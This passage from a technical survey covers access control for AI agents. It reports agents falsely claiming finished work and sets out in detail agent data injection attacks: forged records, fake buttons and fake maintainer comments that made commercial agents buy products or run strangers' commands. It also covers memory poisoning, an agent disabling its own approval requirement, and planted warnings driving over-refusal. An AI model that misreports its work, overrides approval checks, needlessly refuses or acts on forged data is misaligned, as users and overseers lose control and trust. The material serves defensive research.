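Agents also make false statements when nobody is attacking them. Most of the 2026 research on this concerns the report that an agent gives at the end of a task. *MCAIR* (2026) defines the failure with two yes-or-no values. Let exec be 1 if the record of the run supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task, and let report be 1 if the final report claims or strongly implies that it did. The report is unfaithful when

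report > exec

which means that the agent claims success without having achieved it. The opposite error, finished work that the agent doesn't claim, wastes time but would rarely get anyone a permission.

Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 real-world sessions with coding agents, and according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes they found. This is a share of those episodes, so it doesn't mean that agents misreported in more than a fifth of sessions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), which describes the same work, notes that most of the episodes took up developers' effort and reduced their trust rather than causing damage.

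*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) starts from users' complaints, some of them from Reddit, and sorts them by what the agent misrepresented.

| What the agent misrepresented | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it had performed | 679 | 10.3% |
| The state of its local environment | 213 | 3.2% |
| Its tools or capabilities | 204 | 3.1% |
| Information it cited | 52 | 0.8% |

In one case, a user found that one of 15 files was unchanged, although the agent had reported changing it. In another, the agent misstated its ability to send email. People post about agents mainly when something has gone wrong, so these shares describe complaints and can't be read as error rates either.

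Other projects have tried to establish more firmly that a particular report was false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collects cases in which an agent admitted, after a user challenged it, that a claim was wrong or unsupported, and compares the claim with the agent's records. One agent reported fixing a database's setup, but its code discarded every command meant to create the tables. The method misses any false report that no user questioned. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reruns the grading program whenever an agent claims success on a run with a failing score, because the original score may have been wrong. If the second grading confirms the failure, the claim was false, though the agent may not have "known" it.

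In access control, a false "the manager has approved this" does the same harm whether or not the agent knew it was false. These studies mostly count claims about finished work, so their figures don't provide a rate for false claims of permission or approval. The nearest category is the 204 complaints about tools and capabilities.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* counts a statement as an overclaim when it conflicts with the agent's own tool records, which are already in its context window. The agents in its tests are under no pressure to lie. Giving an agent accurate records therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate report, which is another reason for the clinic not to rely on the agent's own count of outside messages.

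### Tools that describe themselves

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server attach annotations to each tool it offers. In a post on what these annotations can and can't do, the MCP maintainers (2026) list four yes-or-no hints about a tool's behaviour.

| Annotation | What "true" means | Default | Value that could relax a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool doesn't modify its environment | false | true |
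| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something | true | false |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | false | true |
| openWorldHint | It deals with outside parties or systems | true | false |

An agent application that uses the Model Context Protocol might skip its confirmation prompt for a tool marked read-only, but the protocol's maintainers point out that a server can set readOnlyHint to true and delete the user's files anyway. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how an application could use a flag that it couldn't trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint. The specification released on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026) keeps this arrangement and requires applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers.

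This rule is easy to follow because all four defaults are the cautious value. A server gains nothing by leaving an annotation out, and an application that ignores an untrusted server's annotations falls back on its strictest behaviour. The application can still accept any warning from an untrusted server, because a warning only adds a check, but it must not let that server's annotations remove one.

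In the logic, trusting a server means adopting the statement "this server controls whether its tools are read-only". A company may reasonably do that for a server its own staff wrote. According to the maintainers, however, most applications treat installing a server as the sign of trust. A user who installs a weather tool has probably not thought about whether the tool's author should decide when confirmation prompts appear.

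MCP messages can include the name and version of the software at each end, but these are no more reliable than annotations. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that senders report this information themselves and the protocol doesn't verify it. It is for display, logging and debugging, and developers shouldn't base security decisions on it.

A credential can rest on what an application claims about itself. Earlier versions of MCP relied on dynamic client registration, in which an application describes itself to a server and receives credentials. South points out that a public registration endpoint creates large numbers of anonymous clients. The server can use the credential to recognize a returning application, but not to identify who runs it. MCP's July 2026 release deprecates this method, though it still works for now.

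Tool descriptions are also a risk because the model reads them. The OpenID Foundation describes demonstrations in which a tool with a harmless name, such as a "random fact of the day" server, worked normally at first and later manipulated other, trusted tools. A hostile description can therefore influence what the agent says about everything else, including its own purpose.

### What an agent card proves

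Agents use the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol to find each other and hand over tasks. Each agent that offers a service publishes a card with its name, provider, web address, skills and login requirements. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows the provider to sign the card but doesn't require it.

To sign the card, the provider first puts its contents into a standard form, so that two copies of the same card are identical down to the spacing. It then computes a signature with its private key. The recipient rebuilds the standard form and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the address or added a skill after the signing.

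A valid signature proves that whoever holds the key signed exactly this card, but not that the holder is honest or competent. The provider writes the list of skills and can sign a false one. The signature may also include a web address for fetching the public key. An impostor can therefore sign a copied card with a new key and give an address for that key, and the signature will still verify. Recipients can avoid this by keeping their own store of keys for providers they know, which the specification allows.

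Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), also distinguishes the integrity of the card from the identity behind it. It describes an attack called shadowing, in which a card imitates a trusted one and changes only the address, so that tasks go to the attacker. A signature check stops this if the recipient knows which key to expect. Ghumare also warns that the card's descriptions and example prompts can carry prompt injection, which a signature does not prevent.

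The card also doesn't prove who is calling, because cards are public and anyone can present one. The A2A Protocol requires servers to authenticate every request with credentials. Servers then decide whether to allow the request based on the authenticated identity and their own policies.

When an A2A agent needs permission partway through a task, it changes the task's status to "authorization required" and explains what it needs. Ghumare stresses that the status change doesn't authorize anything, and that a credential obtained for one interruption doesn't automatically cover later messages in the same task. By default, the credential must reach the agent through a channel separate from the conversation, so a message such as "the manager says go ahead" doesn't meet the requirement.

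### People declare purposes too

Hospitals and companies already let staff state their reasons for requesting access, which could be an argument for accepting the same from agents. In 2005, Ji-Won Byun, Elisa Bertino and Ninghui Li proposed purpose-based access control for databases that hold personal information. The user states a purpose with each request, and each item of data has sets of allowed and prohibited purposes. The purposes form a tree, so permission for "marketing" also covers narrower purposes beneath it, such as marketing by email. A prohibition overrides a permission.

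The system also checks whether the user's role permits the stated purpose. A billing clerk can obtain a customer's address for billing, but someone in marketing who types "billing" can't. A dishonest clerk can still gain access by stating a false purpose, but only if her role permits that purpose.

The same check would help with an agent that needs very few purposes. If the clinic runs a separate agent for booking appointments and entitles it to state only "scheduling", the check rejects "treatment" from that agent, whatever messages it has read. The check doesn't help with the nurses' agent, because that agent's list has to include "treatment", which is the only purpose an attacker needs it to state.

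Many hospital systems have an emergency override that lets a doctor or nurse who gives a reason open a record that the rules would normally deny them. The system records the event and someone reviews it later. Hospitals accept the risk of abuse because a patient may die while a doctor looks for somebody who can grant access.

A caller who falsely claims to be a doctor at another hospital may also persuade a nurse to open a record. But to fool ten nurses, the caller would have to persuade each of them, and one may become suspicious and warn the rest. If all ten nurses use the same agent, wording that works on one copy is likely to work on the others.

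### A false claim leaves a record

Override works for staff largely because of what happens afterwards. An agent's false claim also leaves a record, often a better one, since software can save everything the agent read before making the claim. How useful that record is depends on what it can deter.

| What restrains staff | What happens with an agent |
|---|---|
| Fear of dismissal or losing a licence | Has no hold on the model or the author of the hostile text, but penalties can reach the organisation that runs the agent |
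| Later review of unusual access | Carries over if the log identifies the agent and preserves what it read |
| The trouble of writing a reason | Largely disappears, because a model can write a plausible reason in seconds |
| The pace at which a person works | Disappears unless the system limits the number of requests |

Review carries over best to agents, but only with proper logs. The OpenID Foundation warns that when an agent uses a person's credentials, investigators can't tell from the logs which of them acted. A nurse could face discipline for something the agent did because of a stranger's email, or blame the agent for something she did herself. The foundation recommends that every log entry identify both the agent and the person it acts for. A reviewer who also has the text the agent read may be able to trace a false claim to the message behind it, though the sender could be impossible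 to hold accountable.

The log should also come from a source other than the agent. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* distinguishes an agent's plan and final report, which the agent wrote, from the log of the tool calls it executed. If the agent writes both the reason for an override and the summary of what followed, the reviewer may receive two versions of the same false claim.

The system could also ask the user to confirm each claim before it takes effect. The claim would then rest on a human statement again, which is probably worth the interruption for rare, serious requests. But confirmation doesn't scale well. South expects users to face thousands of authorization requests as agents multiply, and warns that they will start approving them by reflex.

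All of these measures are limited because review comes after the access. A clinic can't undo the disclosure of a patient's diagnosis the way a bank can sometimes reverse a payment. A rate limit at least caps how many records an agent can open before somebody checks the log. For emergencies, the clinic could leave the override to the nurse, on a screen that the agent has no tool for. She could still open any record she urgently needs, but a message telling the agent there is an emergency would not give it access to more records.

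## Attributes taken from retrieved content or a changeable environment

When a support agent reads a refund ticket, the model receives the approval field and the customer's description as one stretch of text. Only the ticketing system can set the field, but letting the agent rely on it and ignore the description is safe only if the model can tell where the description ends. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that outsiders can often write text that a language model mistakes for one of the system's own fields.

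### An agent that keeps to its task

Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection. It is a form of indirect prompt injection in which the agent continues the user's task but uses forged facts. In the better-known form, instruction injection, the agent abandons the task and follows the attacker's orders.

The facts at risk are those that a tool or the agent software generates by its own logic, such as who sent an email, who wrote a comment or which tools have already run. Choi and colleagues call these facts trusted data. Untrusted data is whatever an outsider can set. An email contains both. The mail service supplies the field names, the message ID and the sender, while the subject and body can contain anything.

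Let I be the instructions in the context window, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text. The sign ‖ means that the text after it sits inside the text before it, and ≈ means that the model's output is almost the same. In slightly simplified notation, instruction injection succeeds when

LLM(I, (T, U ‖ A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ A, (T, U))

The left side describes what happened, which is that the attacker's text arrived inside untrusted data. The model's output is nevertheless what it would have been if that text had been part of the instructions. Agent data injection has the same left side and a different right side:

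LLM(I, (T, U ‖ A)) ≈ LLM(I, (T ‖ A, U))

Here the output is what it would have been if the mail service itself had supplied the attacker's text.

Suppose a nurse asks the clinic's agent to send a test result to the address in Dr Osei's latest email. A stranger has emailed the clinic, and the body of his message imitates the start of another email, apparently from Dr Osei, with a different address in it. The agent mistakes this for Dr Osei's latest email and sends the result to the stranger. A filter that searches for instructions would miss his message because it doesn't contain any.

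Outsiders can also steer an agent without forging an origin. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes "data injection", a broader attack than agent data injection. In its example, an agent puts retrieved news into an email for the user and sends an attacker's link along with it. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of a transfer that the user requested, but to a bank account that an attacker chose. A rule that accepts account numbers only from the company's own records would stop that transfer. But agent data injection can defeat this rule if a model decides where the number came from.

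### Boundaries that a parser respects

Agents often receive tool results in JSON, which puts names and values in quotation marks and encloses each record in braces. These boundary characters are called delimiters. If an email's body contains a quotation mark, the tool "escapes" it by adding a character that marks it as ordinary text, so a parser, a program that reads the format by fixed rules, never mistakes it for a boundary. Escaping is an effective defence against older attacks such as SQL injection, in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command, because these attacks need delimiters that match the syntax exactly.

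A language model infers the structure of a text from patterns it learned in training, not from fixed rules, so it may treat a character that merely resembles a boundary as a real one. The number of emails the model identifies can then differ from the number in the tool's output, even though the tool has escaped everything correctly.

Choi and colleagues measured this on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all from the second half of 2025. Their 157 test cases used emails, calendar events, GitHub comments and similar data, with questions such as who wrote the first comment. On JSON, the models returned the attacker's data in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks. On web page data, they returned it in 33.3% to 100%, with both OpenAI models at 100%. Web agents don't escape the delimiters in their page summaries, so the attacker could use the real delimiters in those tests.

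With GPT-5.2, substitutes that no parser would accept still worked in 35.8% to 43.3% of JSON cases and 20.0% to 53.3% of web cases. The completeness of the forgery mattered more than the exact characters. Across the six models, fake JSON records with a consistent structure succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases, while fragments that didn't form a valid record succeeded in only 11.8% to 20.0%.

### Forged buttons, authors and histories

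The same weakness affected commercial products. Web agents typically give the model a simplified page in which every button has a number. Choi and colleagues wrote a product review that imitated a "Read More" button and reused the number of the real "Buy Now" button. When an agent summarising reviews tried to click "Read More", it clicked "Buy Now" instead and bought the product. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser, but failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gives buttons random identifiers that a reviewer can't predict.

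Forged authors worked on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A developer asks the agent to fix an error by applying whatever the project's maintainer recommends in a GitHub discussion. A stranger's comment contains what looks like a further comment from a maintainer, and the agent runs the stranger's command on the developer's computer. The developer's request is in effect an access rule:

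permit(command) = (role of the person who proposed it = maintainer)

GitHub records the correct role, and the agents generally refused commands from people they identified as outsiders. The rule failed because a model both read the attribute and applied the rule.

The same three agents also accepted a forged record of a tool call. When asked to review a proposed code change, they read a description that imitated the record of an earlier tool call showing harmless code, and they approved the change without looking at the real code. Choi and colleagues reported all of these problems to the companies before publishing, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged them.

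Approval prompts didn't prevent these attacks. Claude in Chrome asked the user to confirm each click, but the message didn't identify the button. The coding agents showed the command along with the model's reasoning that the maintainer had recommended it. Choi and colleagues conclude that users would probably approve. They didn't measure this, but it is hard to dispute. The problem differs from approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts, because even a careful reader gets a false explanation.

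The security guidance for the code editor VS Code advises people to review the tool inputs and not only the agent's explanation. This would reveal a payment to the wrong account. It helps less with a forged author, because the command looks the same whoever proposed it. A better approval prompt would show the author's name and role, fetched from GitHub by ordinary code.

### Defences against the wrong kind of text

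Choi and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to test defences. They ran 96 of its user tasks on GPT-5.2 with 108 new data attacks, and used 935 of the existing instruction attacks for comparison. Instruction attacks succeeded in 0.0% to 0.7% of cases with every defence, but the results for data attacks were very different.

| Defence | What it does | Data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own training | | 49.1% |
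| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Has a model judge whether each action fits the user's task | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Fixes a plan before outside text arrives | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds an unpredictable suffix to each field's name | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policy | Has a model without tools extract values from outside text | 25.0% |
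| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where values came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Applies policies to tool calls and their arguments | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence on values | 0% |

The gap between 49.1% and 0.2%, the figure for instruction attacks on the undefended agent, probably exaggerates the difference between data attacks and instruction attacks. The data attacks were new, while the instruction attacks were familiar ones that Li and colleagues suspect many newer models have been trained on. A model trained on forged records might resist data attacks better. The reasons particular defences failed are more lasting evidence than these figures.

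Prompt Guard flagged 326 of the 935 instruction attacks and none of the data attacks, because it searches for instructions and the forged records contain none. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the 108 data attacks. It referred the other 14 to a human, but correctly identified the injected data as the cause in only one case. Its poor performance is understandable, since the nurse did ask for a test result to be sent to Dr Osei. Fixing the plan in advance doesn't help much either, because the attacker changes a value that goes into the plan, not the plan itself.

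CaMeL keeps outside text away from the model that chooses the tool calls. If a task needs an address from an email, a second model extracts it, and the first uses it without reading the email. This keeps instructions in the email from reaching the first model, but a forged record can still lead the second to return the wrong address. In the normal version, a programming error removed the origin labels from extracted values, so the policies didn't treat them as untrusted. The strict version stopped every attack but completed only 36.5% of tasks without an attack, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent.

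A perfect score may also be partly due to attacks that never took place. *MetaPI* (2026), which turns ordinary agent tests into injection tests, also recorded no successful attacks on CaMeL. But it notes that CaMeL works differently from the agent used to choose the injection points, and that many CaMeL runs never reached those points.

Progent did well when a policy restricted the argument that the attacker had changed, and it still completed 81.4% of tasks. Its remaining weakness is that someone has to anticipate which arguments to restrict.

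Random field names were nearly as effective and interfered little with the agent's work, with 83.3% of tasks completed. If the field is called "sender_" followed by six random characters, a stranger can't forge it without guessing those characters. In the separate tests of the six models, random names reduced the attack success rate on JSON to 3% or less. The attacks that still worked in AgentDojo mostly added a whole item to a list, such as a fake payment in an account history. The agent included the item in its total without checking the field names. A clinic that limits an agent's daily spending should therefore have ordinary code add up the payments.

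Stripping outside text of everything that resembles a delimiter also worked fairly well, but the models' accuracy on JSON without attacks fell from 81.2–84.8% to 67.9–72.3%. Web addresses and file paths contain many of the same characters as delimiters.

### Reading the sender from the mail system

In all of these attacks, the underlying records stayed correct. The mail server still held one message from a stranger, and GitHub still listed the author as an outsider. Whether a forged sender affects an access decision therefore depends on how the sender value reaches the decision point.

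Suppose the clinic allows the agent to act on a message only if a staff member sent it. In one design, the agent's tool call contains the message's ID, and the decision point looks up the sender on the mail server. The server returns the stranger's address, so the decision point denies the request. In another design, the agent includes "sender = Dr Osei" in the tool call. The decision point then tests a value that passed through the model, and the forgery causes it to permit the request. The sender is an issued attribute in the first design and a claimed attribute in the second, even though everyone involved may still think of it as data from the mail system.

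The safer design still has a gap, because the model chooses the message ID. It could supply the ID of a genuine message from Dr Osei along with the address from the forged one. The mail server would correctly confirm that the message came from Dr Osei, and the result would go to the stranger. The rule also has to connect the sender with the address, for instance by requiring the address listed for Dr Osei in the staff directory. As *MetaPI* points out, separating data from instructions doesn't establish that a value is authorized for a particular action.

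*SPILLWAY* (2026) makes part of this connection in code. The program that executes tool calls indexes identity fields, such as email addresses, from the results of trusted tools. The agent can send something to an address it found in a tool result only if the address is in the index as the right type of value and doesn't also appear in free text, or if a delegation rule covers it. The model can't add anything to the index, even if it misreads a message.

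*SPILLWAY*'s approach relies on accurate identity fields, and it explicitly excludes tool providers that put an attacker's values in them. Outsiders can sometimes write metadata directly. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) considers systems that label each measurement with its source, and notes that an attacker could influence the label by registering their own data source. Email has a simpler version of the problem, since senders choose the name displayed beside their address. A decision point that reads this name directly from the mail server still gets whatever the sender typed.

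In a small experiment in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026), changing an authoritative record had a much larger effect than forging the label beside it. Xiao planted false compliance warnings in documents to make agents refuse legitimate work. The agents had instructions to check warnings against authoritative records, and each piece of text had a label showing how far to trust it.

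| Share of tasks refused | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False warning with an honest tag | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| False warning with a forged tag | 0% | 20% | 7% |
| Approval record also changed | 100% | 93% | 93% |

When the approval record changed, refusing was the correct response. The forged tags made little difference, apparently because the agents consulted the records as instructed. But this test had only 15 tasks, each run once, and in a second set of 16 publishing tasks, forged tags raised Gemini's refusals from 25% to 38%. A decision point that always consults the record is more dependable than a model that usually does.

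Xiao's main experiment shows a risk of designing agents to be more cautious. Across 51 tasks, adding an instruction to put caution first raised the share of tasks blocked by false warnings from 9.8% to 86.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. Decision integrity doesn't rule out such blocking, because the warnings only cause denials.

### Document stores and memories

Many agents search a store of documents and add the relevant passages to the context window. The store becomes an attribute source when an access decision depends on what the agent finds there. If a clinic's agent looks up whether physiotherapists may see X-ray reports, anyone who can edit the page it finds can change the answer without forging anything. An attribute from the store is therefore only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy person who can write to it.

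*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) classes retrieved documents, logs, stored memories and other agents' messages as "writable context". An agent may read and quote this material, but the material can't set protected parts of an action, including which tool is used and whether someone has approved the action. The paper calls using it this way "authority laundering", which lets text that anybody could have written count as an approval.

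*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) applies ABAC to the same problem. It gives each document store an integrity label and avoids all rules about tool-call arguments because attackers may manipulate the arguments. That seems too strict, since a payment limit works no matter who chose the amount, and Progent was effective because it restricted arguments.

Memory causes a further problem because it carries text from one session to the next. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes the process with two equations. Let Mₜ be the contents of the agent's memory after session t, and let τₜ be the full record of that session, including tool results. Then

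Mₜ = update(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

When the user makes a new request xₜ, the agent retrieves some of what earlier sessions left behind:

cₜ = retrieve(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

If a tool result in session 3 contains a stranger's text, that text is part of τ₃ and can enter M₃. It may then appear in c₉, six sessions later, even if the stranger has done nothing since and every later tool result is genuine.

Memory carried between sessions undermines the clinic's fifth condition, which requires that the session has read no outside messages. After a supplier's email caused a denial, the nurse could start a new session, and the count of outside messages would return to zero. If the agent has memory, the new session may begin with text from that email even though the count is zero. The clinic would have to carry the count over with the memory, or prevent sessions that read outside messages from saving anything.

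Memory can also remove the evidence of where a statement came from. A memory update may extract facts from a session or merge them with older entries. "An outside email gave this as Dr Osei's new address" could easily become "This is Dr Osei's address". A person or program reading the entry later could not tell from it alone that a stranger supplied the address.

Researchers have found this weakness in many systems. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) identify four channels through which text can enter memory and nine weaknesses that make those channels exploitable. In their tests, agents that saved and retrieved memories more readily were easier to exploit, and existing defences against prompt injection didn't cover these attacks. One of the channels requires only false content, because an agent may save corrupted tool results during its ordinary work,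 as *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes.

*MemPoison* (2026) reports that checking entries before the agent saves them is a much less effective defence against attacks that go beyond directly corrupting an entry. An attacker can spread false content over several entries or make it matter only in a particular later situation. A check that examines entries one at a time may find each of them harmless.

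Memory is still useful for preferences such as a nurse's letter format, where a false entry is an annoyance. But if the agent's memory contains the manager's approval for all payments to a certain supplier, that entry is a claim by someone whom the system may no longer be able to identify. The decision point should check the payment system, which records approvals when the manager gives them.

### Conditions that an agent can change for itself

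Hu and colleagues require environment values to be "tamper proof". This is hard to reconcile with giving agents tools to change things, since access rules may depend on some of those same things. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (2025), a survey of access control for systems with several models, notes that the context of a request can include any information about the user, the model, the resource or the environment. One scheme it covers counts user prompts among the attributes. A broader context is more likely to include something the agent can alter.

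For example, if the agent can swap shifts on the clinic's duty roster, a hostile message could get it to put an off-duty nurse on shift and then request a record in her name. The decision point wouldn't catch this by reading the roster directly, because the roster would list her as on shift. An agent that can set an attribute effectively has the permissions that attribute unlocks. The clinic could let the agent propose a swap and have the ward manager confirm it.

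Some organisations derive a document's sensitivity from the folder that holds it, so an agent with permission to move files can also reclassify them. Folders can also affect the agent's own instructions. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) describes agents that load certain files into the context window for all of a user's projects, for one project or for one session, depending on the file's location. An agent that can write to the folder for all projects can influence sessions unrelated to its current task.

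Settings matter most when they control the checks. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-v3qc-wrwx-j3pw* (2026) documents a flaw, since fixed, that let an agent running on the OpenClaw software turn off the requirement that its commands be approved. Listing the settings that an agent mustn't change is unreliable, because developers keep adding settings and may forget to update the list. OpenClaw's developers replaced such a list with a short list of settings that the agent may change, and the software now rejects all other changes, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026). Settings that control checks also need protection from every tool that could change them. The VS Code guidance warns that requiring approval for edits to sensitive files doesn't guarantee that commands or other tools won't change those files.

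Location can mean several things when the requester is an agent. A hospital may permit access only from its own network, on the assumption that any requester there is a staff member in the building. An agent on a hospital server always meets the network condition, even when the nurse it works for is at home. If the agent can also run commands on other machines, it can choose which location the decision point receives. A rule that depends on the nurse's location has to test the location of her own device.

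Risk scores are harder to protect because they are meant to depend on what the requester does. Many security systems calculate a score from recent activity and restrict access when the score rises. Some of the data may be text that the monitored party wrote. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes a system for investigating intrusions, notes that cloud logs contain fields supplied by the intruder's own software. It proposes giving the scoring code only a salted hash of those fields, a scrambled value that shows whether two entries match without revealing their text. The prototype doesn't yet do this.

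Hashing prevents the wording of a log entry from influencing the score, but the agent's actions can still change it. Suppose the clinic denies access when more than 5% of an agent's requests that day have been refused. An agent with 3 refusals in 50 requests has a score of 6% and loses access. If a hostile message then leads it to make 20 routine requests that the clinic permits, the score falls to 3 in 70, or about 4.3%, and access returns. The clinic could instead deny access after three refusals in a day, however many requests succeed. Further requests can't lower that count, so text that arrives after the third refusal can't restore access that day.

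## Attributes inferred by a language model

If the clinic doesn't trust the agent's account of why a nurse wants a record, it can have a separate language model infer her purpose from the conversation. Purpose is then an inferred attribute, which means a model derives its value from context. Designers disagree about how much the model should decide. Some let it permit or deny the request, while others have it fill in attribute values that a fixed policy then uses to make the decision.

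### Why purpose and risk tempt designers

A directory can store a nurse's role because it stays the same from one request to the next. The purpose and risk of an action depend on how it relates to what a person asked for, so nobody can look them up. Ma and colleagues, who built MetaPermit, point out that a rule about a payment tool can't distinguish a legitimate transfer from a theft unless somebody lists every legitimate payee. Agents also take on tasks that no policy author foresaw, a problem that Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025) address in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model*.

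In their design, an agent submits a goal, and a language model drafts the list of tools and operations that the goal requires. Every tool has a risk score that the company set beforehand. The model combines the scores of the listed tools into one figure R, for instance by taking the highest, and states its own uncertainty v on a scale from 0 to 1. The system grants the permissions automatically unless

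R > θ_risk or v > θ_uncertainty

where the two θs are thresholds that the company chooses. Above either threshold, a security officer decides. In one example, an agent wants to isolate a hacked database. This takes a firewall tool with a risk of 9.5 out of 10 and a restore tool with a risk of 7.0, so with a threshold of 8.0 the request goes to a person. An agent that posts a daily count of sales leads needs only tools scored 3.0 and 2.0, and gets its permissions at once.

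If ordinary code took the maximum of the listed tools' risk scores, the result would be hard for an attacker to lower, because a list that includes the firewall tool could never score below 9.5. Fleming and colleagues have the model do this calculation, which loses this protection for no obvious benefit. The uncertainty score has no such fixed minimum, and text that causes a model to draft a bad list may also cause it to report high confidence. Fleming and colleagues leave attacks on both scores to future work. They also assign each tool a risk score regardless of its arguments, so posting to Slack scores 2.0 whether the message contains a count or the whole customer list.

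### Models that return the verdict

Zisad and Hasan (2026), in *LLMAC*, replace the policy with a language model. They tested this on a homework system with seven policies, one of which bars anyone from grading an assignment before it has two reviews. A program generated 10,000 requests, each with the correct decision and an explanation, and they trained Mistral 7B, a small language model, on a tenth of them. The trained model reached 98.5% accuracy, against 58.5% for an attribute-based access control (ABAC) baseline.

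That gap reveals little about ABAC. The generator computed the correct decisions from the policies, so rules that score 100% already existed. The ABAC baseline got every grading request wrong, but a rule can check the number of reviews as easily as the clinic's rule checks the number of outside messages. Zisad and Hasan also leave prompt injection to future work.

*A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reasoning engine, separate from the agent's own model, that would weigh identity, relationships, the setting, the user's intent, and legal and cultural norms. The engine could redact or summarise information instead of refusing access, so that a junior analyst gets an overview of a financial report while a senior manager gets the figures. It would combine a neural part that interprets the context with a formal part that enforces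 the rules, so that a language model doesn't decide alone. This is a position paper without experiments.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence of how well models judge permission. It holds an operation fixed and changes only the evidence that authorizes it. For example, a refund might have an active delegation behind it in one version and a revoked one in another. A guard that always approves or always refuses therefore gets half the cases wrong. Two of the eight guards tested, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, made no mistakes on 160 cases. Another, which ran on Nemotron, approved 58 of the 80 forbidden operations.

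Another test used 1,215 requests from public examples for two policy engines, which are programs that evaluate formal access rules. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly denied ten requests and wrongly approved one, letting a user view a folder because he owned a document inside it. Safeguard refused 174 of the 767 requests that the rules allow. The policy engines get every answer right because their decisions define the right answer. So when the facts and rules are already written formally, a model can only add errors and delay.

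Companies nevertheless rely on model verdicts for coding agents, where formal facts about the user's wishes are scarce. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that allows or blocks an agent's riskier actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results, because they can contain hostile text, and the agent's prose, because the agent might argue for a bad action. In tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and allowed 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded the user's authorization. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history.

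These verdicts may still be more accurate than the human decisions they replace. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among their approval prompts. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier caught 89%. The figures are Anthropic's own, and the testers had less reason to read carefully because they were not working on their own projects. OpenAI reports that a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approves 99.1% of the actions sent to it in internal use. That figure shows how rarely the reviewer interrupts people but does not measure its accuracy.

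### MetaPermit's five attributes

Ma and colleagues use a language model to infer attributes for each proposed tool call, but not to decide whether to allow the call. The model fills in five attributes, choosing from a fixed set of values.

| Attribute | Possible values | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| intent_is_action | true, false | Whether the user wants something done or is only talking |
| intent_clarity | clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible | How well the request can be understood |
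| intent_risk | high, low | Whether the action could do irreversible harm or disclose private data |
| intent_tool_alignment | direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned | How the tool serves the user's goal |
| intent_input_alignment | aligned, misaligned | Whether the user's request justifies the arguments |

The policy engine then goes down an ordered list and applies the first rule that matches.

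| Rule | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user wants no action | deny |
| 2 | The request is incomprehensible | deny |
| 3 | The tool is misaligned | deny |
| 4 | The arguments are misaligned | deny |
| 5 | The request is ambiguous and the risk is high | deny |
| 6 | The risk is high and the tool is only supporting | deny |
| 7 | The risk is low | permit |
| 8 | The request is clear and the tool is direct or prerequisite | permit |
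| 9 | Anything else | deny |

The attributes allow 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 96 combinations, and only eight of them lead to a permit. An auditor could check all 96 in an afternoon, which is an advantage over a model that returns verdicts without following explicit rules. The first eight rules cover every valid combination, so the default deny catches only invalid or incomplete ones. If the program can't parse the model's answer at all, it treats the request as incomprehensible and high-risk, with a misaligned tool and misaligned arguments, and the policy denies it.

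Risk also has little effect on the decisions in the list. If the request is clear, the tool is direct and the arguments are aligned, the engine permits the call at either level of risk.

### Alice's refund

Ma and colleagues illustrate the process with a refund. Alice asks her agent to return a $1,500 overpayment to Bob. The agent reads her transactions, one of which contains a note from an attacker, Eve, who impersonates Alice and asks for $1,500 to be sent to Eve. The agent takes the note as Alice's request and proposes the transfer to Eve.

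The inference model receives Alice's request, the description of the payment tool, the proposed arguments and the results of earlier tool calls. It returns

(true, clear, high, direct, misaligned)

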